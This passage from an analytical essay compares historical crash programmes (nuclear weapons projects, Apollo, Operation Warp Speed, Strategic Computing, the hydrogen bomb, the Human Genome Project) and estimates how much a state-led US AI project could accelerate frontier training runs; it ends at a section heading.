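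The Soviet project is harder to fit into this account. Hymans includes it among the projects whose scientists had real autonomy. But Holloway describes secret police representatives in every nuclear plant, and a rumour among the scientists that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed. Kurchatov and Khariton did make important technical decisions, such as copying the American design. So the theory can still hold if autonomy means that scientists make the technical choices, even if they work in fear. But this makes the theory harder to test, because a historian who knows that a project succeeded can usually find some decisions that its experts made.

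Interference probably did great damage in Iraq, but it cannot explain why Britain and France took twice as long as the United States, since Hymans considers those three projects well managed. Differences in money and priority are a more likely reason.

#### Secrecy and protection

A state that has to hide its project cannot buy equipment openly or build very large plants. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Vipin Narang (2017) argues that how a state pursues the bomb affects its chances of getting it. Some states sprint, building as fast as they can without fear of being stopped. Others hide their work, while still others rely on a great power to tolerate it, which Narang calls sheltered pursuit.

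According to Switzer's (2024) review of Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*, only South Africa succeeded among the ten states that tried to hide a project. The three sheltered states, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, all got the bomb. (Narang's ten hidden projects differ from Hymans's ten later ones, which include Pakistan and North Korea.) Only major powers could sprint, and all of them already have nuclear weapons.

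Protection seems to have helped states finish, but not quickly. By Hymans's dates, the sheltered projects took 15, 18 and 29 years, while South Africa's hidden project took five. This may be partly because a hidden project has to finish before anyone discovers and stops it. A slow hidden project is therefore likely to fail, while a slow project under a great power's protection can still succeed. Narang's pattern could explain both the many failures and the long average duration of the successful projects.

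Hymans accepts that inspections and export controls may have done some good, but doubts that they caused the slowdown, because they were weak until the early 1990s. Inspectors did not notice Iraq's large secret project before the Gulf War. This is a good argument against giving inspectors most of the credit, but a less convincing one against the idea that secrecy slowed projects, because a state that fears discovery has to hide its work even if inspectors would have missed it. Switzer also cautions that Narang's theory is a useful rule of thumb, not a statistically testable model.

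#### Weaker industry, and who chose to try

The later states also had less industry, on the whole, than the first four nuclear powers. Hymans replies that money was not the problem. The states that succeeded had an average income of $3,773 per person when they started, compared with $5,520 for those that failed. But income is a poor measure of industrial skill. Libya's oil revenue could pay for imported machines, but it could not quickly produce engineers who knew how to run them.

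Many of the states best able to build a bomb did not try. MIT News' *3 Questions* interview with the proliferation specialist R. Scott Kemp gives Italy and Sweden as examples of countries that developed centrifuges but never made weapons. Kemp says most countries have stopped short like this, apparently satisfied with having the ability. According to Switzer, Narang found that Japan and West Germany kept the ability to build a bomb in reserve while relying on American protection. If capable states drop out, the average project becomes slower even if every state is getting better at the work.

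This makes it hard to test forecasts about what an industrial country could do. Hymans quotes Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American weapons programme, who wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised and determined society could build a bomb in under three years. They gave Germany, Taiwan and Brazil as examples. Brazil had given up after 12 years, but Germany has not tried since the Second World War.

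### The foundation a state can use

Published knowledge shortens a project only if the state has people who understand it and the industry to use it. When US officials began to worry about secret centrifuge plants, they tried to estimate how much this mattered. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes 1964 forecasts by Union Carbide, a company that worked for the American nuclear programme, of how long each type of country would need to build a centrifuge plant.

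| Type of country | Without American knowledge | With some American knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | Could not do it | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

On these figures, similar knowledge saves an industrial country three years and an intermediate country two years. A non-industrial country needs the knowledge and a good deal of other help, and still takes longer than an industrial country working alone. But the forecasts were uncertain. In 1960 the company had thought an industrial country would need only five years.

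*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that such barriers have largely disappeared and that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes and found that 14 countries had succeeded with very few people and simple technology. At Union Carbide in the early 1960s, no more than 15 people learned to make all the parts and ran a group of linked centrifuges within 15 months.

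That team had advantages that few new nuclear states would share. It worked for a large industrial company and started from the Soviet design that Zippe had brought to the United States. It was also building a small demonstration, which is much easier than building a plant that can enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp counts how many states built centrifuges, while Hymans measures how long states took to get a bomb. Kemp also accepts that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that politics and bureaucracy seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. But Kemp expects such problems to stop only a few future projects, whereas Hymans expects them to slow or stop most projects in developing countries.

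Pakistan had help beyond published science. In the mid-1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from a Dutch plant, and Pakistan bought equipment from foreign suppliers. Its project still took 18 years by Hymans's dates, more than four times as long as the Soviet one. Both countries had stolen designs, but the Soviet Union also had a strong community of physicists and a government willing to put hundreds of thousands of people to work on the project.

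Hymans dates the start of Iran's project to 1985. Iran later received centrifuge technology from Khan, and Hymans treated its slow progress as further evidence of mismanagement. Politics outside the project also mattered. Shaw (2022), in another review of *Seeking the Bomb*, reports Narang's view that the 2015 nuclear agreement delayed Iran's programme and strengthened domestic opposition to a bomb. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Iran had not tested a bomb by then, 40 years after the project began. Its case cannot show how long the engineering takes, because it is unclear how many of those years its leaders spent trying to build a weapon as fast as they could.

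## How did crash programmes in other technologies turn out?

Crash programmes in other fields mostly succeeded if researchers already had the key ideas at the start, and mostly failed if they did not. The hydrogen bomb is an exception, because physicists found its central idea after the government had committed to building it.

The table lists seven programmes, starting with those that had the most to build on. Costs are in the money of the time unless marked otherwise.

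| Programme | Known at the start | Cost | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | How to design the vaccines, with one already in human trials | About $18 billion | 7 months | Two vaccines in use by December 2020 |
| Apollo, 1961–69 | Large rockets and short human spaceflights | $98 billion (2008 dollars) | 8 years | Moon landing |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | How to read DNA, slowly and at high cost | $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | 10 years to a draft, 13 to finish | Human genome sequence |
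| Hydrogen bomb, 1950–52 | Good fission bombs, but no workable fusion design | No reliable separate total | 2 years 9 months | First test in November 1952 |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, 1946–61 | Reactors, but none fit to power an aircraft | $1.04 billion | 15 years | No flight on nuclear power |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Fast-improving chips, but no general method for machine intelligence | $1.0 billion | 10 years | Useful parts, but no intelligent machine |
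| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Programming languages based on logic | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | 10 years | Research computers that industry did not want |

Only Warp Speed, Apollo and the hydrogen bomb came close to the Manhattan Project's combination of funding and urgency. Levin and Maas estimate that the Human Genome Project spent the equivalent of $400 million a year in 2020 prices, and several countries shared the cost. Strategic Computing spent about $100 million a year. Apollo's peak share of GDP would have been about $21 billion in 1988, roughly 200 times Strategic Computing's annual spending. The two computing programmes are therefore good examples of starting too early, but weak evidence about what a much larger programme could have done at the time.

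### Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 for a Moon landing before the end of the decade, NASA had sent one astronaut into space, for 15 minutes. But engineers had been building large rockets for two decades. German V-2 rockets reached space in 1944, and by 1961 both superpowers had missiles that could fly between continents. The F-1, the engine that would lift the Moon rocket, began as an Air Force project in 1955. In April 1961, a month before Kennedy's speech, a prototype of its combustion chamber produced more thrust in a test than it was designed for.

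The remaining problems were hard, but engineers could work on them by testing. In 1962 unstable combustion destroyed an F-1 engine. The engineers had no theory that showed how to prevent this, so they tried many designs for the plate that sprayed fuel into the chamber. They set off small bombs inside running engines to see which designs returned to steady burning. The work took about three years and roughly 2,000 full-scale tests. A poorer programme could not have afforded so many tests and would probably have taken much longer.

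Roland and Shiman (2002) contrast the computing programme with Apollo in their history of it, *Strategic Computing*. NASA had to make more than seven million parts work together, but it could plan the job because all the components were "in hand or within reach". Roland and Shiman argue that no plan can connect components that nobody has invented yet.

Apollo probably brought the first crewed Moon landing forward by a long time. The only other contender, the Soviet Union, gave up in the 1970s. After the last Apollo landing in 1972, nobody landed again for at least 50 years. Once the race was over, background progress towards a landing was close to zero.

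Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme for Covid-19 vaccines, was much shorter because it had far less left to do. Its two fastest vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Researchers had already solved three problems with this approach:

- In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemically altered mRNA causes much less inflammation than the ordinary kind.
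- Other teams had developed tiny fat particles that carry RNA into cells. American regulators approved the first drug to use them in 2018.
- After the SARS and MERS outbreaks, researchers knew that a coronavirus vaccine should target the spike protein. In 2017 a team published two small changes that hold the protein in the shape it has before it enters a cell, which produces better antibodies.

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Moderna finalised the sequence of its vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May. The programme therefore started after the design work but before large trials and mass production.

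Money could speed up both of these. The government paid companies to make doses while trials were still running, knowing it would have to throw them away if the vaccine failed. It backed six vaccines of three types, which was a sensible precaution because two never received American authorisation and a third did not receive it until 2022.

However, Warp Speed may have done little to bring forward the first vaccine. Pfizer refused American money for development, and its partner BioNTech had support from the German government. In July 2020 the United States agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine worked. Pfizer would probably have finished its trial at about the same time without that promise, and American regulators authorised its vaccine first, on 11 December. The programme probably made more difference to Moderna, which received nearly $1 billion for development,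 and to the number of doses available in early 2021.

The search for an HIV vaccine shows how much the earlier research mattered. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years and many billions of dollars later, there was still no working vaccine, because HIV mutates quickly and evades the immune system, and researchers did not know how to overcome either problem.

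### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In May 1946 the US Air Force began paying for research on a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. According to *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology of the project, a 1948 study predicted that such an aircraft would take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion. Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion in spending.

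Its engineers worked on two kinds of engine. In General Electric's, air flowed through the reactor, which heated the air and drove it out of the back of the jet. In Pratt & Whitney's, liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to the engine. By 1961 engineers had run jet engines on nuclear heat on the ground and studied shielding in flight, but had not built a prototype aircraft. The GAO, the US government's audit office, reported these results in a 1963 review and quoted the Atomic Energy Commission as saying that the project had from the outset needed breakthroughs in materials, shielding and reactor design.

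The programme lacked a reactor hot enough to drive a fast aircraft and light enough to fly, with a shield that protected the crew. More money could pay for tests of new materials, but an effective shield would still be heavy, because stopping gamma rays takes mass.

Frequent changes of plan also hampered the programme. The Air Force had planned a first test flight for 1956, but the Secretary of Defense abruptly cancelled the test aircraft in 1953, according to the Air Force Materiel Command. The auditors found that the Defense Department had taken more than two years to answer one important question from the Atomic Energy Commission, and that $17 million worth of buildings had gone almost unused. They concluded that such a complex project needed more stable objectives to reach its goal efficiently.

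Poor management does not fully explain the failure. The auditors looked mainly at administration, not at whether the changes of plan were reasonable, and some of the changes probably were. The Air Force had started its ballistic missile programme in the same year, and ordinary bombers kept gaining range. By the late 1950s a nuclear bomber would have been much less useful than it had seemed in 1946. A programme that starts early and takes 15 years runs a greater risk that its sponsor will no longer want the result.

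The research still had some uses. The Atomic Energy Commission said that its work on heat-resistant materials and shielding had helped to develop reactors for spacecraft, but it could not estimate how much time or money this had saved. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which worked on the aircraft's reactor, ran the first reactor with molten-salt fuel in 1954. Several companies are now developing molten-salt reactors for power stations.

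### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

In 1983 the US defence research agency DARPA set out to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It planned to improve chips, computers and AI software together, and to combine them in three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for planning battles. Roland and Shiman found that DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme over ten years. It cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant before either met the plan's goals, although the Navy received two useful planning systems.

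DARPA lacked the AI software it needed. It had counted on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Programmers could write one that worked for a particular task, but nobody could produce the general-purpose version that the plan required. Researchers also couldn't find a reliable way for a computer to turn camera data into a coherent picture of its surroundings.

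The hardware improved much faster than the software. The plan called for machines that could carry out ten billion instructions a second. By May 1991 a computer that Intel had developed with DARPA's support could do 8.6 billion arithmetic operations a second, but machine intelligence was hardly any closer. DARPA gradually dropped the goal of machine intelligence and put its effort into fast computers for scientific problems.

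In hindsight, the hardware target was also far too low. A leading AI chip of 2022 could do roughly 100,000 times as many operations a second as the target. Today's AI systems use neural networks, which learn from huge amounts of data instead of following rules written by people. Some researchers were already studying neural networks in the 1980s, but no budget of the time was large enough to buy the computing power to train one on today's scale. DARPA therefore lacked both a suitable method and the machines needed to show how well neural networks could work.

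The programme had more lasting results than the nuclear aircraft project. Its speech recognition and language projects met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. It paid for a service that let university researchers have their own chip designs manufactured, and it helped make computers with many processors practical. Its DART software planned the loading of military transport. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's value in the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI under the programme, but they give no calculation.

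Japan's Fifth Generation project began a year earlier with similar hopes. The government and the computer industry planned a new kind of computer that would work out what its user wanted and then do it. They based it on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $40 million a year, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

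Japan's Fifth Generation project missed many of its goals, according to a June 1992 *New York Times* report reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The project was ending, and the government was offering its software free to anyone who wanted it. According to the report, the project's technical path had been a reasonable choice in 1982, but the computer industry had since gone another way. Ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted a special machine for logic. In the terms of Tewari's model, the project had a low ρ: it had committed to one kind of machine and could use little of the progress that others were making.

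Some specialists judged the project more kindly. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software, and for its large gains with parallel computing. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the critics used the wrong test, because the government had wanted basic research for the whole world, not commercial products. By that standard the project did fairly well, and it also trained at least hundreds of engineers. But it had promised much more than research, and in 1992 its head acknowledged criticism that it had failed to achieve "such grand goals".

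Japan kept to its original technical path for ten years, while DARPA tried at least eight management schemes in the same time. Neither programme produced an intelligent machine, which suggests that the lack of a method mattered more than how officials ran the work.

It is harder to say whether these programmes slowed AI down. They encouraged researchers to work on rules and logic instead of neural networks, and the disappointment that followed made AI harder to fund for some years. But DARPA's billion dollars was mostly additional money, and part of it went to parallel computing, which neural networks later needed. Any delay was probably small, because AI was decades away in either case.

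### Did Truman's order hasten the hydrogen bomb?

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to make light atoms fuse and release energy. On 31 January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman publicly told the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" on the weapon (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In a letter of the same day, he asked the commission to find out whether the bomb was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department (Truman, 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). These instructions were more cautious than the order for a crash programme that Truman is often said to have given that day.

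Scientists at Los Alamos had been studying one design, the "classical Super", since the war. A fission bomb would ignite a small amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, which would then ignite a long cylinder of deuterium, a more common form. Within months of Truman's order, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and a colleague, working by hand, found that the design would need far more tritium than a 1946 calculation had suggested. That summer Ulam and Enrico Fermi found that the deuterium probably wouldn't keep burning even if it ignited. The *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, a 1952 internal account, says the tritium result alone made the economics of the whole programme highly questionable.

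The solution came in early 1951, when Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller proposed using the energy of the fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. Teller added a second essential part within about a month. Los Alamos adopted the idea almost at once and tested a device on 1 November 1952, 33 months after Truman's order but only about 20 months after Teller and Ulam's first paper. If the idea would have come in early 1951 even without Truman's order, a government that waited for it could have tested a bomb at nearly the same time.

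In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, makes the best case that the order did not produce the idea for the new design. He compares the idea to the discovery of fission. Physicists in the 1930s who wanted to release nuclear energy would have worked on almost anything except the chemistry that led to fission. Likewise, he thinks, no amount of work on the classical Super would have led to the new design, and Ulam found his part of it while studying fission bombs. By Bethe's account, the laboratory's theorists had also already spent about half their time on fusion weapons between 1946 and 1949.

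However, some of Bethe's own evidence points the other way. The number of theorists at Los Alamos rose from 22 to 35 during 1950. Bethe also believes that Teller's despair at the failure of the classical Super drove him to an invention he might not have made in calmer conditions. Teller would have had much less reason to despair if the country had not been waiting for his bomb. Bethe was also not neutral. He had defended the advisers who opposed the programme in 1949, and he wrote most of the article in 1954, in anger at a book that attacked them.

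The order therefore probably hastened the idea, mainly because it made people discover sooner that the old design would not work. Ulam checked the design on his own initiative, so he might have done so without the order, but fewer people would have been looking for an alternative. The gain could have been a few months or a few years. Soviet physicists found a similar design in 1954, which suggests that a determined group could find it, although they already knew the Americans had tested a working device.

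Members of Congress asked in 1953 how much time the country had lost by not starting in 1946. Teller answered four years and five months, and the physicist John Wheeler gave a similar figure. *The Super, The System, and Its Critical Problems*, a dissertation on the project, is sceptical of such answers. In 1946 Los Alamos had few staff, no large supply of tritium and no computer that could do the full calculation. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, told Congress that progress would have been impossible without the computers that became available from 1951.

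Computers may not have been so essential, since the Soviet Union tested a simpler fusion device in 1953 after doing most of the calculations by hand. But an American crash programme in 1946 would have funded the classical Super. It might have found the flaw by 1947 or 1948 and begun looking for a better design, so it could still have finished before 1952. It would hardly have saved the full four years, because the new design also depended on the better fission bombs that Los Alamos first tested in 1948.

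Even in 1950, starting without a design led the government to misdirect some of its effort. It built large reactors in South Carolina, partly to make tritium for a hydrogen bomb that turned out to need much less of it. Meanwhile, it had no plant to make lithium-6, the solid fuel that a practical weapon would use. The 1952 device ran on liquid deuterium instead and was far too large to be a weapon. The United States did not test designs with the solid fuel until 1954.

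### Did Celera overtake the Human Genome Project?

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a plan to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998, when it had finished less than a tenth of them, the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of laboratory equipment founded a company, Celera, to do the job in three years. Celera had several hundred new machines that needed little human attention. The public project first mapped where each large piece of DNA belonged. Celera skipped this slow step, broke up the whole genome at once and had computers fit the fragments together.

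On 26 June 2000 the two groups announced their drafts together at the White House.

| | Start | Draft | Time to draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | October 1990 | June 2000 | 9 years 8 months |
| Celera | May 1998 | June 2000 | 2 years 1 month |

The public project bought new machines as it went, whereas the crew of a slow spaceship cannot change their engines, so this case only partly resembles that of a spaceship that leaves later and catches up with the first one. The project spent its early years on maps, smaller genomes and better methods, and did most of the reading in the last year and a half before the draft. By June 2000 its laboratories were reading more than 1,000 letters a second.

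Celera also relied on the public project's results, which were free for anyone to use. It had planned to read each part of the genome about ten times on average, to avoid gaps and mistakes, but it cut this to about five and filled in with public data. The five readings took nine months from September 1999. At the same speed, ten would have taken nearly 18 months, until early 2001. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera could not have assembled its draft without their data, but Celera's scientists disputed this.

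Celera therefore caught up with the public project despite starting eight years later, but did not clearly overtake it. Without the public data, Celera would probably have produced its draft some months after the public one. It also stopped at the draft, while the public project published a much more complete sequence in 2003. Celera's short duration is a good example of a late project building on earlier work, in this case eight years of research that had taken a great deal of public money.

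### Why the historical record is misleading

Governments tend to start crash programmes when success already looks near, so the programmes seem faster than they would if governments started them at random. In April 1961 Kennedy asked in which space project the United States could beat the Soviet Union. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a Moon landing, because neither country yet had a big enough rocket, and thought a crash programme could achieve one by 1967 or 1968. Roosevelt approved a larger atomic bomb project only after the British had reported that a bomb was feasible, and Warp Speed chose vaccines that were already in trials or close to them.

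The illustrative model shows how large this effect can be. In the model, the programme that started in year 16 took one year and brought the technology forward by three years, while the one that started in year 0 took five years and brought it forward by 15. If governments start programmes only when so little work is left, people who study the results will conclude that a crash programme takes a year, and they may overestimate how much it achieves. The fastest programmes can make the least difference, and Warp Speed's effect on the first vaccine may be an example.

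Fear, by contrast, can make a government start before the science is ready. Truman gave his order after a Soviet test, and DARPA won support for Strategic Computing partly because the Fifth Generation project alarmed Congress.

The second bias is that people remember successes and forget failures. Politicians who want a large programme call for a new Manhattan Project or a new Apollo, never for a new Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA let the programme end in 1993 without an announcement and that its directors never mention it when they list the agency's successes for Congress. DARPA had commissioned their book, but an official later withdrew support because he thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it, so Roland finished the book without DARPA's money.

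Officials can also hide a failure by changing the goal. Strategic Computing became a programme to build fast computers, and it produced them. Historians who judge a programme only by its final aims will therefore count too many successes.

Suppose governments start ten programmes. Five have a strong foundation, and four of these succeed after three years each. The other five start too early, and only one succeeds, after ten years. If everyone forgets the failures, the record consists of five successful programmes that took 4.4 years on average. A government considering another early start would find this record very encouraging, although its real chance of success is one in five and the programme would probably take ten years.

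The seven programmes in this section can't be used to estimate how often crash programmes succeed, because they are well-known cases and not a random sample. Such lists can mislead even careful writers. Levin and Maas argue that a large engineering effort will probably be able to produce AGI at some point, because the most comparable projects all succeeded. They name the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two large physics instruments. They mention Strategic Computing only in a footnote, as a case in which DARPA misjudged how close it was to success. They add there that even if nine out of ten attempts at AGI come too early, the possibility of the tenth is worth taking seriously. That is a good reason to prepare for a successful crash programme, but not to expect any particular one to succeed.

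## Would a state-led AI project speed AI up or slow it down?

A state-led project that pooled American companies' computing power could probably bring the largest AI training runs forward by about a year. It is much less clear that it would bring AGI forward. Companies were already on course to spend about as much as a crash programme would, so the state would add little money, and merging rival laboratories could easily delay work by months. A government could also use its control of the project to slow AI down.

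### What the US government has done since 2024

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a race for AGI, and officials soon took up the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The government has since launched two large AI initiatives, but neither is meant to build AGI.

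President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, on 24 November 2025. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to combine government supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models in one platform, which researchers will use on at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling research productivity.

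Genesis is not a crash programme in the sense used here. The order specifies no funding, and several of the department's duties depend on money Congress has already approved. The department gets no power to take over companies' chips or staff, though companies can take part through partnership agreements. A commentary published by CAFE similarly contrasts the bomb, which the government owned, with Genesis, a platform built with private partners on commercial terms that were still undecided. Genesis might speed AI up indirectly, for instance if researchers use it to design better chips, but private companies will still build the most capable general models.

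On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Despite its name, it is a task force for coordinating policy. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations and AI companies among the groups the task force will deal with. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The White House has released few details.

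| | AI Manhattan Project, as Berg and Ho imagine it | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a far larger AI model | Use AI in scientific research | Coordinate policy and report on risks |
| Who builds the leading models | One project started by the government | Private companies | Private companies |
| Computing power | Pooled from private firms | Government supercomputers and partners' services | None announced |
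| Money | 0.4% to 0.8% of GDP a year | Whatever Congress provides | None announced |

### Where the two-year gain comes from

Berg and Ho estimated that a national project started in mid-2025 could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4.

Berg and Ho estimated the computing power in two ways. One starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% spent on hardware. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, provides 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar, and they assume that this improves by 30% a year. If the chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, using a number format that doubles that speed, they complete 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

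The other method starts from NVIDIA's sales. American companies already had about $99 billion worth of AI hardware, and on past trends they would add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 they would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho estimate that a 100-day run would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations. An H100 does roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the running assumptions of their first method give a figure closer to 1.9 × 10^29, which is almost exactly their headline estimate.

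How much time a national project would save depends on how fast private training runs would have grown without it. They had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase would take four and a half years, from July 2025 to the end of 2029. The national project would reach that size two years earlier.

The same reasoning turns any increase in computing power into time. If a project multiplies the computing power of the largest developer by m, and training runs grow by a factor of g each year, then:

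Years gained = ln(m)/ln(g)

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. At fourfold annual growth, a fourfold increase equals one year of growth, and a fivefold increase equals about 14 months.

A two-year speed-up would take a 16-fold increase, so another factor of three or four is needed. It must come mainly from using nearly all the chips for a single run, since companies were already on course to spend as much money as the project. Companies divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers. A project that put 27 million chips on one run for 100 days would have few left for anything else, and its partners would lose much of their income during that time.

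The second year is therefore harder to get than the first. Berg and Ho acknowledge that developers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, and suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected to train. A project that skipped the tests might train an enormous model badly, but running them would take chips and months that the estimate leaves out.

Pooling computing power is also a one-off gain. A project that starts with four times as much is a year ahead, but it eventually falls behind if its computing power grows more slowly than the companies' would have.

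### How much could a state still add?

Berg and Ho made their estimate in July 2025, so the gain would be smaller if private training runs have grown faster since then. The table keeps their date for the national project and varies only the growth rate of private training runs. The last column assumes a fourfold gain from pooling.

| Annual growth in private training runs | Companies reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP | Gain from the full project | Gain from pooling alone |
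|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Early 2031 | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 4 times | End of 2029 | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 5 times | May 2029 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 6 times | December 2028 | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |

The gain from pooling changes little because it depends on each company's share of the chips, but it would shrink if one company pulled ahead. If the largest developer already had half the country's AI chips, pooling could only double its computing power, which is equivalent to six months of growth if computing power grows fourfold a year.

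Private money was not scarce in 2026. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland, Bloomberg) reports that investors had valued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $965 billion, about four times what a project on Apollo's scale would spend in a year. A company can't spend its valuation, but the figure suggests that a leading developer with a convincing plan could raise very large sums without the state.

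The historian Adam Tooze sees private leadership as the main difference between AI and the atomic bomb project of the 1940s. In a *Financial Times* column, cited here in its Arabic translation, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), he describes the bomb project as a model of state-directed industrial policy. AI came out of Silicon Valley after research spending had moved from the public to the private sector. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash and later turned to Wall Street. Business leaders with large conflicts of interest are in charge of AI, whereas scientists, soldiers and officials ran the bomb project.

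If Tooze is right about the financing, a state takeover could slow AI down by frightening investors away, and the government would have to replace their money before it added to total funding. But if the AI boom ended in a financial crash, background progress would slow, and a state project of the same size would bring the technology forward by much more than it would during the boom. The case for state money is therefore weakest during a boom, when politicians are most likely to talk about AI.

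A government can offer some things that companies cannot buy, and the most useful is probably electricity. Berg and Ho calculate that their training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the average consumption of New York City. Power stations above three gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho think the government could get the power much sooner by giving the project first claim on power from gas-fired plants already planned for 2027, or by requisitioning the output of existing ones. The Defense Production Act would allow this, because it lets the government put its own orders first, much as the Manhattan Project did with its AAA rating.

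Priority for electricity would speed AI up only to the extent that a shortage of electricity was holding companies back. Berg and Ho note that many of the planned plants were already meant for data centres, so the priority would partly just move power from one AI developer to another.

The project would also have much less time than if it had started in 2025. If it started in December 2026 and bought its own chips at $244 billion a year, by the end of 2027 it would have one year's purchases. That is enough for about 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days on Berg and Ho's assumptions, or a quarter of their target. To get close to the target, the government would have to take over chips that companies already own, which would bring the risks of a merger.

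### What could a merger cost?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, is the fullest discussion of these risks. It suggests that pooling would speed up American development if nothing else changed, but that a centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic and that having fewer projects could reduce innovation. China might also speed up in response or try to obstruct the American project. The note reaches no conclusion on whether the United States would be faster or slower overall.

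The quality of management may affect a project's speed as much as bureaucracy does. An AI laboratory's progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run, how to collect data and what to do when a training run goes wrong. When several companies compete, the best-run one determines how fast the frontier advances. A merged project has only one set of managers, who may not be the best.

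Suppose five laboratories have equal computing power but advance at speeds of 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150 because some have better managers. The frontier advances at the speed of the fastest, 150. Merging all five creates a project with five times the computing power of any one of them. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, roughly as in Gan's model, the project is about 2.24 times as fast as a single laboratory with the same managers. With average managers, its speed is about 224, well above 150. But if bureaucracy and security rules slow it by a third, the gain disappears.

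The loss of competing ideas could be more serious if AGI needs a new method. If five independent laboratories each had a 30% chance of finding the method within a year, the chance that at least one would find it would be 83%. If a single project pursued only its leaders' two favourite ideas, the chance would fall to 51%. The project could avoid this by keeping several rival teams, as the Manhattan Project did with its methods of enriching uranium, but it would then have to divide its computing power again. A government programme can also pursue the wrong idea for years, as DARPA did by relying on expert systems in Strategic Computing.

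A merger might also combine the best methods that companies now keep secret from each other. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that current and former researchers at leading laboratories believe some single insights could make training ten times as efficient. At fourfold annual growth, a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth, which is more than pooling the chips would add. How much a merger would gain depends on how many such insights remain secret. The same report says leaks are extremely common, so the laboratories may already know most of what their rivals know.

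### Security rules and foreign staff

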